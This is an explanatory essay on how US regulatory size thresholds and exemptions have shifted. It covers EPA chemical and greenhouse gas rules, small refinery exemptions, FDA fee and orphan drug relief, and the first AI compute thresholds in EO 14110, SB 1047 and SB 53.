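Congress tightened the inventory again in December 2019. In the annual defense bill, it added many PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals used in products such as nonstick coatings and firefighting foam, and set their threshold at 100 pounds. Under the bill, more PFAS join the list without a new vote or an EPA rule. Each is added on January 1 of the year after EPA completes certain steps, such as publishing a final estimate of its toxicity. Nine more joined for 2025, bringing the total to 205.

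This mechanism ties the exemption to scientific findings, whereas the 1986 schedule tied it to dates. The list therefore stops growing if EPA stops assessing chemicals.

The 100-pound threshold for PFAS at first covered less than Congress may have expected, because EPA still let companies ignore the chemicals in dilute mixtures. Companies often use PFAS at low concentrations, so many could leave them out of their calculations. EPA ended this exemption for PFAS in 2023 and kept the threshold at 100 pounds.

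## Greenhouse gas permits and small refineries

EPA could lower the reporting threshold for mercury to 10 pounds because Congress had let it change the thresholds in the reporting law. The Clean Air Act gave the agency no such power over the thresholds for air pollution permits. EPA raised them for greenhouse gases anyway in 2010, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The Court later ruled on an exemption for small oil refineries. That exemption began as temporary relief through 2010, but EPA was still granting it in 2026.

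### A hundred tons of carbon dioxide

The Clean Air Act requires two kinds of permit for large stationary sources of pollution. A company needs a construction permit before it builds or substantially alters a plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some types of plant. To get one, it must study the plant's effect on the air and use the best available control technology for each regulated pollutant. A plant that could emit at least 100 tons a year needs an operating permit, which lists all of its pollution duties in one document and adds few new ones.

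Congress intended these permits for heavy industry. A 1977 Senate report said the construction permit was reasonable for steel mills and power plants but might not be for a junior college's new heating plant. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, told the Senate that the program would not cover houses, farms, hospitals or grocery stores.

The thresholds worked for pollutants such as soot and sulfur dioxide, but burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than these. A typical gas boiler releases about 1,200 tons of carbon dioxide for every ton of nitrogen oxides, a conventional pollutant. The act also counts what a source could emit if it ran at full capacity all year, so a gas boiler with about twice the capacity of a large home furnace would emit roughly 100 tons of carbon dioxide, enough to require an operating permit.

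In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and in 2010 EPA limited them in the exhaust of new cars. In EPA's view, any pollutant it regulated under one part of the act also counted toward the permit thresholds. Hotels, apartment buildings and large stores would have needed permits when the car standards took effect on January 2, 2011. The exemption would have almost vanished because EPA had started counting another gas, even though the threshold was still 100 tons and the buildings were emitting no more than before.

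### EPA raises the numbers

EPA estimated what would happen if it applied the statutory thresholds to greenhouse gases, and what would happen under higher ones.

| | Before greenhouse gases counted | At 100 or 250 tons | Under EPA's 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permits a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 | About 1,600 |
| Sources needing operating permits | Under 15,000 | 6.1 million | 15,550 |
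| Yearly cost to permit offices, construction | $12 million | $1.5 billion | $36 million |
| Yearly cost to permit offices, operating | $62 million | $21 billion | $69 million |

Under the statutory thresholds, construction permits would have taken up to a decade, and the newly covered sources would have spent $147 billion on operating permits. By EPA's estimate, those thresholds would have covered 78% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the higher ones covered 67%. Raising the thresholds let EPA exempt more than 99% of the 6.1 million sources and reduced coverage by only 11 percentage points.

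EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) set the higher thresholds in steps. From January 2011, a plant that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants also had to control greenhouse gases if its project added at least 75,000 tons a year. From July 2011, a source that could emit 100,000 tons a year needed permits for its greenhouse gases alone, and changes to such a source needed a permit if they added 75,000 tons. These amounts are in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how strongly it warms the planet.

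EPA chose these levels because it thought permit offices could handle them. The higher threshold also covered plants of roughly the same size as the threshold Congress had set for other pollutants, because a set of gas boilers that emits 100 tons of nitrogen oxides emits about 120,000 tons of carbon dioxide.

The agency presented the relief as temporary. It promised to consider a lower threshold by 2013 and to study smaller sources by 2015, but ruled out going below 50,000 tons before April 30, 2016. In 2012 it decided to leave the thresholds unchanged. Congress had set no deadline for lowering them, as it had for hazardous waste.

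Congress had written thresholds of 100 and 250 tons into the statute, so EPA needed a legal reason to depart from them. It relied on three judicial doctrines. An agency may depart from the literal words of a law when they produce absurd results or when the law would be impossible to administer, and it may carry out a large task one step at a time. EPA maintained that the permit requirements had to cover greenhouse gases and that it could adjust only the thresholds and timing.

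### The 2014 ruling

Texas, the US Chamber of Commerce and several industry groups, among others, challenged EPA's rules in court. An appeals court refused to consider their challenge to the higher thresholds because the change had only relaxed their duties and so had not injured them. The Supreme Court did consider the thresholds, because EPA's whole reading of the law depended on them.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices on this point, first rejected EPA's premise that the Clean Air Act forced it to count greenhouse gases toward permit thresholds. The thresholds apply to "any air pollutant", but since 1978 EPA had read that phrase to cover only pollutants it regulated. Scalia reasoned that EPA could also have read it to exclude a gas that sources emit in such large quantities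 that the thresholds stop making sense.

Scalia then held that EPA's reading was unreasonable because it would have overwhelmed the permit offices and given the agency power over millions of small businesses without clear permission from Congress. EPA itself had said that the program would become unrecognizable to the Congress that designed it.

EPA could not justify that reading by raising the thresholds, because an agency may not rewrite a clear number in a statute. Scalia found it hard to imagine a less ambiguous term than a number. The government also could not defend the rule as a decision about which violations to pursue, because the act lets private citizens sue polluters, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. A hotel would have remained at risk even if EPA took no action against it. Protecting the hotel therefore required changing the law, which only Congress can do.

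Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues agreed with the majority that 250 tons was far too low a threshold for carbon dioxide, but disagreed about what to exempt. The majority read an unwritten exception into "any air pollutant", so greenhouse gases no longer counted toward the permit thresholds. Breyer would have read the exception into the word "source" instead, which would have let EPA exempt small emitters and still require permits from large ones. A factory that emits 500,000 tons of carbon dioxide and 50 tons of other pollutants would need a permit under his reading but not under the majority's.

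Breyer's reading fits the purpose of a size threshold better, since Congress used the number to exempt small sources and gave no sign that it meant to exempt particular gases. The majority's reading has the advantage of not letting an agency choose its own number. Under either reading, the original thresholds of 100 or 250 tons could not work for a gas that nobody had in mind when Congress chose them.

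Congress could have prevented the problem by giving EPA the power to adjust the thresholds, as it did for toxic releases in 1986 and as the EU later did for the training-compute threshold in its AI Act. Without such power, an agency that finds a threshold unworkable can apply it anyway, stop counting the new substance or ask for a new statute. EPA lost even though courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so a similar rule would now be even less likely to survive in court.

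### What survived

By a vote of seven to two, the Court let EPA keep the first step of its rule. EPA can still require plants that need a construction permit anyway, because of other pollutants, to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases. The government told the Court that these "anyway" sources produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and that the sources added by the later steps produced about 3%. These figures do not match EPA's 2010 estimates, but they suggest that the ruling removed few emissions from EPA's control. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, concluded in its commentary *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that the decision would have little effect on EPA's control of greenhouse gases.

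The Court left the 75,000-ton threshold for these plants in place but told EPA to justify whatever number it used. EPA may ignore amounts too trivial to matter, but the Court noted that the agency had not chosen 75,000 tons on that basis. EPA removed the rejected parts of its rules in 2015 and proposed a formal minimum in 2016. According to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding is Final* (2026), the 75,000-ton test still applied in February 2026, more than eleven years after the ruling.

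The greenhouse gas permit requirement may not last, because it covers only pollutants that EPA regulates under the Clean Air Act. On February 12, 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Trinity Consultants says the permit requirement may fall if the withdrawal survives in court, unless EPA's power-plant standards provide another basis for it. In September, EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 power-plant standards and proposed to repeal the rest. The law firm Davis Polk expects the litigation over the February withdrawal to reach the Supreme Court. If EPA wins, every plant could emit greenhouse gases without a federal construction permit limiting them, and no threshold would be needed.

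### Relief for small refineries

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007, requires refiners and importers to supply a rising amount of renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, in gasoline and diesel. Each year, EPA converts the national target into a percentage of each company's fuel. Under a 10% standard, a refiner that makes 1 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel must blend in 100 million gallons of renewable fuel or buy credits from companies that blended more than required.

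Through 2010, the law automatically exempted every refinery that processed no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, averaged over a year. If a study by the Department of Energy found that the rules would cause some small refineries "disproportionate economic hardship", EPA had to extend their exemptions for at least two more years. A small refinery could also petition EPA "at any time" to extend its exemption because of such hardship, one year at a time.

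The threshold applies to each refinery separately, so a large company can own an exempt one. HollyFrontier owned two of the three refineries in the case that reached the Supreme Court.

The 75,000-barrel threshold has not changed since 2005, but the number of exempt refineries has risen and fallen several times. The figures to 2017 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions* (2021).

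| Year of the duty | Small refineries exempted | How |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2010 | All | Automatic |
| 2011 and 2012 | 24 | Energy Department study |
| 2015 | 7 | Petitions |
| 2017 | 35 (as of 2021) | Petitions |
| 2025 | 29, of which 11 by half | Petitions |

The rise after 2015 happened because the Trump administration granted many more petitions than its predecessor. Outsiders found it hard to check the decisions because EPA treated the refineries' names and its reasons as confidential business information. The biofuel producers who sued over three exemptions had to use news reports and company filings to work out which refineries had received them.

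### The HollyFrontier ruling

The producers argued that EPA could not extend an exemption that had already ended. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020 and canceled the three exemptions. Under its reading, small refineries would gradually move into compliance, and one that went a year without an exemption could not get another. The court also found errors in EPA's analysis of the refineries' hardship.

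In June 2021, the Supreme Court reversed the first part of that decision by six votes to three in *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association*. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people ordinarily speak of extending something after it has expired, as when a student asks for an extension after an essay deadline has passed. He also noted that refineries could petition "at any time". He argued that the law would be an odd way for Congress to phase out the exemption, since even under the producers' reading a refinery that won an exemption every year could keep it forever.

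Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought that "extension" most naturally means prolonging something that still exists. Each side offered a plausible account of Congress's purpose, but the majority said it could not choose between the two accounts and decided the case on the wording.

In his last argument, Gorsuch identifies the real weakness in the law. Congress set an end date for the automatic exemption but not for the extensions, and it did not limit how many extensions a refinery could receive. The producers' reading would have closed the exemption to refineries that had once complied, but it would not have set an end date for the rest. The schedule for toxic releases, by contrast, did not provide for petitions for relief.

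### Three administrations

The ruling allowed EPA to extend lapsed exemptions, but the agency still had to find that a refinery faced hardship. The Biden administration had sided with the biofuel producers in the case, and Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, warned that the refineries' victory might be short-lived.

In 2022, EPA denied more than 100 petitions, including some it had earlier granted. It reasoned that refineries recover the cost of credits through fuel prices, so the standard causes none of them disproportionate hardship. For example, if the standard is 12% and a credit for one gallon costs $1, compliance costs 12 cents per gallon of gasoline or diesel. If that cost raises the wholesale price by 12 cents, a refinery that complies breaks even on the rule, while an exempt refinery that sells 500 million gallons a year gains $60 million.

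Small refineries reply that they cannot always pass on the cost, especially if they have little blending equipment and must buy credits in advance. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the denials in 2024, which left EPA with a backlog of petitions dating back to 2016.

On August 22, 2025, EPA (2025) decided 175 petitions from 38 refineries for 2016 to 2024. It granted 63 full exemptions and 77 half exemptions, denied 28 petitions and found 7 ineligible. The half exemptions revived a policy from the first Trump administration for refineries that face only partial hardship. EPA noted that these refineries would have received no exemption under the Energy Department's 2011 method.

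In November 2025, EPA ruled on 16 petitions from 8 refineries, covering 2021 to 2024. On August 3, 2026, it ruled on six more, granting one in full and two in part (Heller 2026, *EPA allows new exemptions from biofuel mandate*). At the end of August, it granted 29 of the 34 petitions for 2025, 18 in full and 11 in part (Jones 2026, *Small Refinery Exemptions Shift RFS Debate*). Those exemptions covered 1.76 billion credits, about 8% of the 22.33 billion that the standard required for 2025.

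None of these changes needed a new statute or a new threshold. Refineries within the barrel limit may ask for relief, but EPA decides which of them get it based on its view of hardship. That view depended on how EPA thought fuel prices worked, and it changed with the president. The Fed's treatment of banks with $100–250 billion in assets has a similar weakness, although the Fed changed its policy through general rules, while EPA can decide case by case.

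### Who supplies the exempted gallons

Who pays for a refinery's exemption depends on whether EPA raises the renewable fuel standard for other companies to make up for it. Suppose refiners make 100 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel and the national target is 10 billion gallons of renewable fuel, so the standard is 10%. If EPA then exempts refineries that make 10 billion gallons, the others still owe 10% of the remaining 90 billion. The country uses only 9 billion gallons of renewable fuel, and ethanol producers and corn farmers lose sales. If EPA instead expects the exemptions and spreads the target over the 90 billion gallons, the standard rises to 11.1%. Biofuel sales stay the same, and the other refiners and importers pay for the exempt refineries' share.

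With this reallocation, the standard still covers fewer refineries, but the total amount of renewable fuel does not fall. The exemption transfers money to smaller refineries from larger ones, and perhaps also from drivers if the higher standard raises fuel prices.

Some refineries had already handed in credits for past years before they received exemptions, and EPA returned those credits. A credit can count only toward the year in which a company generated it and the next one, so credits from 2022 or earlier could not be used for 2024 or later, and returning them would hardly affect future demand for biofuel. EPA decided not to reallocate the exemptions for 2016 to 2022 and planned to propose reallocation for 2023 onward.

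Biofuel producers accepted that distinction but still disputed the exemptions. The Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, questioned whether the exemptions were justified but did not expect them to reduce the use of renewable fuel (*RFA Says EPA Taking ‘Reasonable’ Approach to SRE Backlog*, 2025). NACS, the trade association for convenience stores, welcomed the planned reallocation and noted that other refiners and importers might have to take on the volumes (*EPA Acts on Petitions for Small Refinery Exemptions*, 2025).

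The argument resumed after the decisions for 2025. Farm groups worried about the number of exemptions but backed EPA's plan to restore the lost volume (AgriNews, *EPA’s small refinery exemptions draw mixed reviews*, 2026). In October 2026 EPA proposed to reallocate all of the lost volume, and Iowa farmers and biofuel producers celebrated (Times Republican, *Farm, fuel groups celebrate EPA proposals to reallocate small refinery exemptions*, 2026).

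Full reallocation protects the biofuel industry from the effects of the exemption, which removes its main reason to oppose the exemption. Refiners that do not qualify bear the cost instead. A refinery that processes 76,000 barrels a day cannot petition for an exemption, however badly the standard hurts it, and under EPA's proposal it would have to cover part of the duty of an exempt competitor that processes 74,000.

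## Drug law: small firms, small pharmacies and small patient groups

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States and oversees the companies that make and sell them. Several of the laws it enforces give relief to small firms, small pharmacies or small patient groups, and a separate law on Medicare prices also gives relief based on size. The thresholds have mostly stayed where Congress or FDA first set them, but the relief has changed in other ways.

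| Relief | Threshold | Since | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a first drug application | Fewer than 500 employees | 1992 | A half-price fee became a full waiver, and the fee rose 46-fold |
| Electronic drug tracing | 25 or fewer pharmacists and technicians | 2024 | The end date moved from 2026 to 2027 |
| Orphan drug benefits | Fewer than 200,000 US patients | 1984 | About half of new drugs now qualify |
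| Exclusion of orphan drugs from Medicare price negotiation | One rare disease | 2022 | Any number of rare diseases since a 2025 law |

### The fee for a first drug application

The FDA charges companies for reviewing their applications to sell new prescription drugs. The fiscal 2027 fee for an application that needs clinical data (results from tests in people) is $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. A start-up with one product owes the same amount as the largest drugmaker.

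The U.S. Congress created user fees in the *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* to pay for faster drug reviews. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no prescription drug on the market paid half the application fee, and had a year after applying to pay it. The full fee was $100,000 in 1993, so the discount was worth $50,000.

In 1997 Congress replaced the discount with a full waiver, but only for a company's first application. That doubled the savings for a company with a single drug, but a company that filed three applications before selling anything would have saved one fee instead of one and a half. Congress also dropped the condition that the company have no drug on the market, then restored it in 2007, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*.

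Employees of affiliates count toward the 500. FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* explains that two companies are affiliates if one controls the other, or has the power to, or if a third party controls both. A 40-person start-up owned by a large drugmaker therefore pays the full fee. So do two start-ups with 300 employees each if the same investor controls both.

The threshold has stayed at 500 employees since 1992, but the relief has grown because the fee has increased. After inflation, a waiver today is worth about 40 times as much as the 1993 discount.

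Other applicants bear most of the cost of the waivers. The law sets a revenue target and requires 20% of it to come from application fees, and FDA sets the fee according to how many paying applications it expects. If the target for application fees is $300 million and FDA expects 75 paying applications, the fee is $4 million. If ten of those applications qualify for waivers, the other 65 applicants must pay about $4.6 million each. As with EPA's plan to reallocate the small refineries' exempted gallons, the program loses little.

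The fee law expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so six times, and the current version ends in October 2027. Each renewal gives Congress a set date to reconsider the exemptions, which it never had for the $10 billion debit-card threshold.

The next renewal may narrow the waiver without changing the 500-employee threshold. In talks with the industry in November 2025, FDA proposed limiting the waiver to US-based applicants, according to the meeting log on its *PDUFA VIII* page. The package FDA published in August 2026 includes this limit, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) says it would restrict the waiver to companies created or organized under the laws of a US state. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that the main trade groups for drugmakers and biotechnology companies supported the agreement. The change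 to the waiver needs new legislation. Under it, a Danish company with 40 employees would have to pay the full fee, though it might avoid this by applying through an American subsidiary, depending on how Congress writes the law.

### More time for small pharmacies

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines out of pharmacies. Its last stage requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to exchange electronic records that identify each package by its own serial number. If a pharmacist found a suspicious bottle, these records could help investigators trace it back through every company that had owned it.

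The industry had ten years to prepare, until November 27, 2023. Three months before the deadline, FDA gave everyone another year. In June 2024 it gave small pharmacies, but no one else, until November 27, 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *FDA Grants Small Dispensers More Time but Nobody Else*). That October FDA also gave temporary relief to larger companies that had connected their systems with their trading partners', or had tried to, but were still having trouble exchanging data. Manufacturers had until May 2025.

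FDA moved the end of small pharmacies' exemption from November 27, 2026 to November 27, 2027, as Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reported in early August.

FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy by the size of the company that owns it, so a tiny branch of a national chain does not qualify. The company must have had 25 or fewer full-time employees licensed as pharmacists or qualified as pharmacy technicians on November 27, 2026. Cashiers do not count, so a store with 60 workers can qualify. Because FDA fixed the date for the count, a company can hire a twenty-sixth pharmacist or technician during the following year and keep the exemption.

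FDA granted the extension because it had not finished the assessment the act requires of whether pharmacies of this size can trace packages electronically. NCPA's *FDA surveying feasibility of DSCSA electronic tracking for small dispensers* (2026) lists the questions: whether the software and equipment are easy to get, whether they cost too much, and whether they fit the way a small pharmacy works. FDA ran its survey in August and September 2026, nearly three years after the original deadline. It still has to publish the assessment for comment and hold a public meeting.

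*Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (NCPA, 2026) reports that more than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers answered. There are about 19,000 independent pharmacies in the country, and those that found tracing hardest had the most reason to reply, so the answers may overstate the difficulty. NCPA, the trade association for independent pharmacies, urged its members to take part. *FDA issues DSCSA exemption for certain dispensers with 26 or more FTEs* (NCPA, 2024) credits earlier relief to more than ten years of NCPA's advocacy.

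The exempt pharmacies must still buy only from authorized suppliers, investigate suspect products and keep access to records of their purchases. But the exemption also covers some of the duties of the companies that sell to them, so the electronic trail for a package can stop before it reaches a small pharmacy, which is the kind of gap a counterfeiter would look for. Nobody has published an estimate of how much fake medicine gets through this way, though the requirement to use authorized suppliers should keep most of it out.

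Like the small refineries' relief, this exemption has outlasted its original end date. FDA can extend it again without a vote in Congress and has not promised to end it in 2027.

### Drugs for fewer than 200,000 people

An orphan drug treats a rare disease. Orphan status is a privilege that requires a small patient group, not a small firm, so the largest drugmakers can claim it too.

The privilege exists because of fixed costs, which also justify exempting small firms. A company that spends $1 billion developing a drug must recover $100 from each patient if 10 million people take it, but $20,000 from each if only 50,000 do. Companies therefore neglected rare diseases, bringing only about ten drugs for them to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983.

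Under the act, FDA will not approve a competitor's application for the same drug and disease for seven years. The company also gets a tax credit for a quarter of its spending on clinical trials, down from half before 2018. Since 1997 it has paid no application fee unless the application also covers a common disease, an exception described in FDA's *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2017* (2020).

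Under the 1983 act, which set no patient limit, a disease was rare if a company could not reasonably expect to recover its costs from US sales. Companies found this hard to prove. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States, and kept the cost test for diseases with more patients.

The privilege has narrowed relative to population, because the threshold has stayed at 200,000 people while the US population has grown from about 236 million to more than 340 million. In 1984 a disease could affect up to 8.5 people in every 10,000 and still count as rare, and now the limit is about 6. If the threshold were indexed to population, like the EU's for online platforms, it would be about 290,000 today.

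Companies nevertheless use the orphan drug provisions far more than they used to. FDA's drug center counted 13 orphan drugs among the 39 new drugs it approved in 2012 (33%), and 26 among the 50 it approved in 2024 (52%).

Higher prices explain part of the increase. At $100,000 per patient per year, a drug with 50,000 patients can bring in $5 billion annually, so a small patient count is no longer a reliable sign of an unprofitable market. Genetics has also divided common diseases into many smaller ones, and a company can get orphan status for the same drug separately for each disease. A drug for ten conditions with 150,000 patients each could treat 1.5 million people, yet each use would fall under the threshold.

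FDA also counts patients only once, when it grants orphan status. AZT, the first drug against AIDS, became an orphan drug in 1985, when few Americans had been diagnosed, and it kept its benefits as the epidemic spread. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that would have ended a drug's exclusivity once its disease passed 200,000 patients. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, arguing that it would weaken the incentive to develop orphan drugs.

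The longest-running dispute is over who decides what counts as a separate disease. Critics say companies divide common diseases into groups small enough to qualify, then earn most of their money from other patients. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 orphan drugs had first reached the market for common conditions, among them the cholesterol drug Crestor and the arthritis drug Humira. Humira's orphan status did not stop competitors from copying it for ordinary arthritis, because orphan exclusivity covers only the rare disease. Critics therefore have a stronger case against the tax credits and fee exceptions than against the exclusivity.

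Companies and many patient groups reply that a narrow group is often a real medical category. The lung cancer drug Xalkori was developed for tumors with a particular genetic change found in about 5% of patients. Giving it to other patients would expose them to side effects for no benefit. Without orphan status, they argue, fewer companies would run trials that require screening about twenty patients to find one who is eligible.

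FDA's rules fall between the two. A company can claim part of a common disease only if the drug would be unsuitable for the remaining patients, because of how it works or how toxic it is. It cannot claim only severe asthma if people with milder asthma could also take the drug. This test works better for genetic markers than a count of patients alone would, but it depends on FDA's judgment about a drug that has not finished its trials.

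Orphan drugs were exempt from the studies in children that FDA requires for other drugs, so a company could claim orphan status for children with a common adult disease and avoid studying the drug in those children. FDA closed this gap itself in 2018 by no longer granting that kind of status.

Another gap opened in 2017, when Congress abolished the fee for supplements, the applications that add a new use to an approved drug. A company could now win approval for a rare disease without paying a fee, then add a common disease through a free supplement. Arnold & Porter reports that the August 2026 proposal would charge half the full application fee for the first such supplement. A supplement that needed clinical data cost about that much before 2017.

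FDA also charges companies a yearly fee for each approved drug, $416,857 for fiscal 2027. Since 2007 an orphan drug has been exempt if its owner has less than $50 million in worldwide revenue. Congress tied the fees to inflation but not the revenue threshold, which would otherwise be about $80 million today. The 2026 proposal would narrow this exemption further by limiting it to drugs approved only for rare diseases.

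### Which drugs escape price negotiation

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, could not negotiate drug prices with manufacturers until Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. The first negotiated prices took effect in 2026. The law exempts drugs on which Medicare spends less than a set amount, which began at $200 million a year and rises with consumer prices.

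The Inflation Reduction Act also exempts some small biotechnology companies' drugs from Medicare price negotiation for the first three years, 2026 to 2028. A drug qualifies if, in 2021, it accounted for at least 80% of the Medicare pharmacy benefit's spending on its maker's drugs and no more than 1% (roughly $2 billion) of the benefit's spending on all drugs. The exemption therefore covers companies that depend on one product, regardless of how many people they employ. A company cannot qualify by shrinking because the measurement year is fixed. It loses the exemption if a larger company buys it. In 2029 and 2030, a price floor limits how far Medicare can cut the prices of these companies' drugs.

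The exclusion for orphan drugs has no end date. Under the 2022 law it covered drugs with orphan status for one rare disease and no approval for anything else. A company that tested its drug on a second rare disease could therefore lose the exclusion if the drug was approved for that disease. Drugmakers said this discouraged research. The law's wording supports their argument, but nobody could yet show how many trials companies had dropped because of it.

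The budget law of July 2025 widened the exclusion, starting with the prices for 2028. A drug can now treat any number of rare diseases and stay exempt. If it is later approved for a common disease, the waiting period before Medicare can negotiate its price starts from that approval. The wait is about seven years for pills and eleven for biological drugs.

The second change helped some of the world's best-selling medicines, including Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, which had worldwide sales of $29.5 billion in 2024. Keytruda won its first approval in September 2014 for advanced melanoma, for which it had orphan status, and was approved for lung cancer in October 2015. Counting from the 2015 approval instead of the 2014 one moves the earliest year for a Medicare negotiated price from 2028 to 2029.

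The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, first put the cost of the wider exclusion at $4.9 billion over ten years. It raised that to $8.8 billion in October 2025 because the first figure had left out some of the affected drugs, including Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs*. The new figure is about 9% of the $98.5 billion that CBO expected negotiation to save when the 2022 law passed. The wider exclusion would cost $10.9 billion if Medicare could negotiate all versions of a drug in the same year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*.

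Democratic critics called the change a gift to large drug companies. The industry and the Trump administration answered that it would sustain investment in rare diseases, and Medicare's administrators gave the same reason when they applied the new rule in September 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Upcoming CMS drug negotiations to cost US $8.8B*. BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) called the gain for Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson unintentional.

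The industry's argument supports the first change much better than the second. Letting a drug treat several rare diseases rewards research that companies might otherwise skip, but an extra year of unnegotiated prices could not have encouraged the research behind Keytruda's first approval, which Merck had finished more than a decade before the 2025 law. The delay might encourage other companies to start with a rare disease, which KFF expects could raise the cost further.

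### Compounding pharmacies

Some pharmacists make medicines themselves, a practice called compounding. A pharmacist might turn a tablet into a liquid for a child who cannot swallow it. Federal law has long exempted this work from FDA approval and factory manufacturing standards, because nobody could run a clinical trial for one child's prescription. State boards of pharmacy do most of the inspecting.

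The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts was licensed as a pharmacy but operated much like a factory. In 2012 it shipped more than 17,000 vials of a steroid used in injections for back and joint pain to clinics in 23 states. Mold had contaminated the vials. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 people with fungal meningitis or other infections, 64 of whom died.

FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but the agency's authority was in doubt. In 2002 the Supreme Court had struck down the advertising limits in the federal compounding law, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest of the law survived. Massachusetts regulators also knew of problems and did not stop them.

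Congress responded in November 2013 with the same statute that set up electronic drug tracing. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* notes that the law was also meant to give FDA more power over compounded medicines. The law created a more strictly regulated category, the outsourcing facility, which can make sterile drugs in batches and sell them to hospitals and clinics without a prescription for each patient. In return, the facility must register with FDA, follow factory manufacturing standards, submit to inspections and report serious side effects. Registration is voluntary, but a company that makes drugs in bulk without registering needs FDA approval for them, as any manufacturer would.

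The 2013 rules depend on the scale and type of a firm's activity, not its size. The Massachusetts company had far fewer than 500 employees and would have been a small business under the drug-fee law. Under the 2013 rules, a ten-person company that ships batches to hospitals needs to register or get its drugs approved, but a pharmacy with 300 employees can stay under state supervision if it prepares medicines only for named patients.

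Firm size still matters only for the registration fee. Congress lets an outsourcing facility with no more than $1 million in annual sales pay a third of the usual fee, but the facility must meet the same manufacturing standards as the others, so the discount doesn't reduce protection for its patients.

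## The first AI thresholds and how they have moved

The 2013 law on compounding regulates pharmacies by what they do, regardless of size. The first AI laws combine regulation by activity with regulation by size. Most start with a measure of activity, the compute used to train a model, and some also consider the developer's revenue. Officials have loosened several of these thresholds since the first appeared in 2023, mostly before they took effect.

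### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, contained the first US thresholds for AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the model from theft and how the model performed in safety tests.

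For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. Such a model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, although it needs far less computing than a chatbot. The order also required reports from owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

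The general threshold of 10^26 operations exempted every publicly known model when Biden signed the order and was aimed at the next generation. The order also directed the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly, and the numbers in the order applied only until it did. The department proposed a rule on quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

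The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order ended. California lawmakers used it in a 2024 bill, and it is now part of the law in California, New York and Illinois. Later executive orders had similarly reused President Carter's $100 million threshold for reviewing regulations.

### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing.

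The cost test would have widened the exemption as computing became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Five years later the same training run costs $25 million, so a developer can use four times as many operations before the law applies.

Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, and the dollar amounts in its thresholds would have risen each year with California consumer prices. No AI law passed since SB 1047 in California, New York or Illinois has an indexed threshold.

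Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any exemption based on compute, including the one in the law he signed a year later.

### SB 53 and the $500 million line

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Their June 2025 report advised lawmakers to include ways to update thresholds, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

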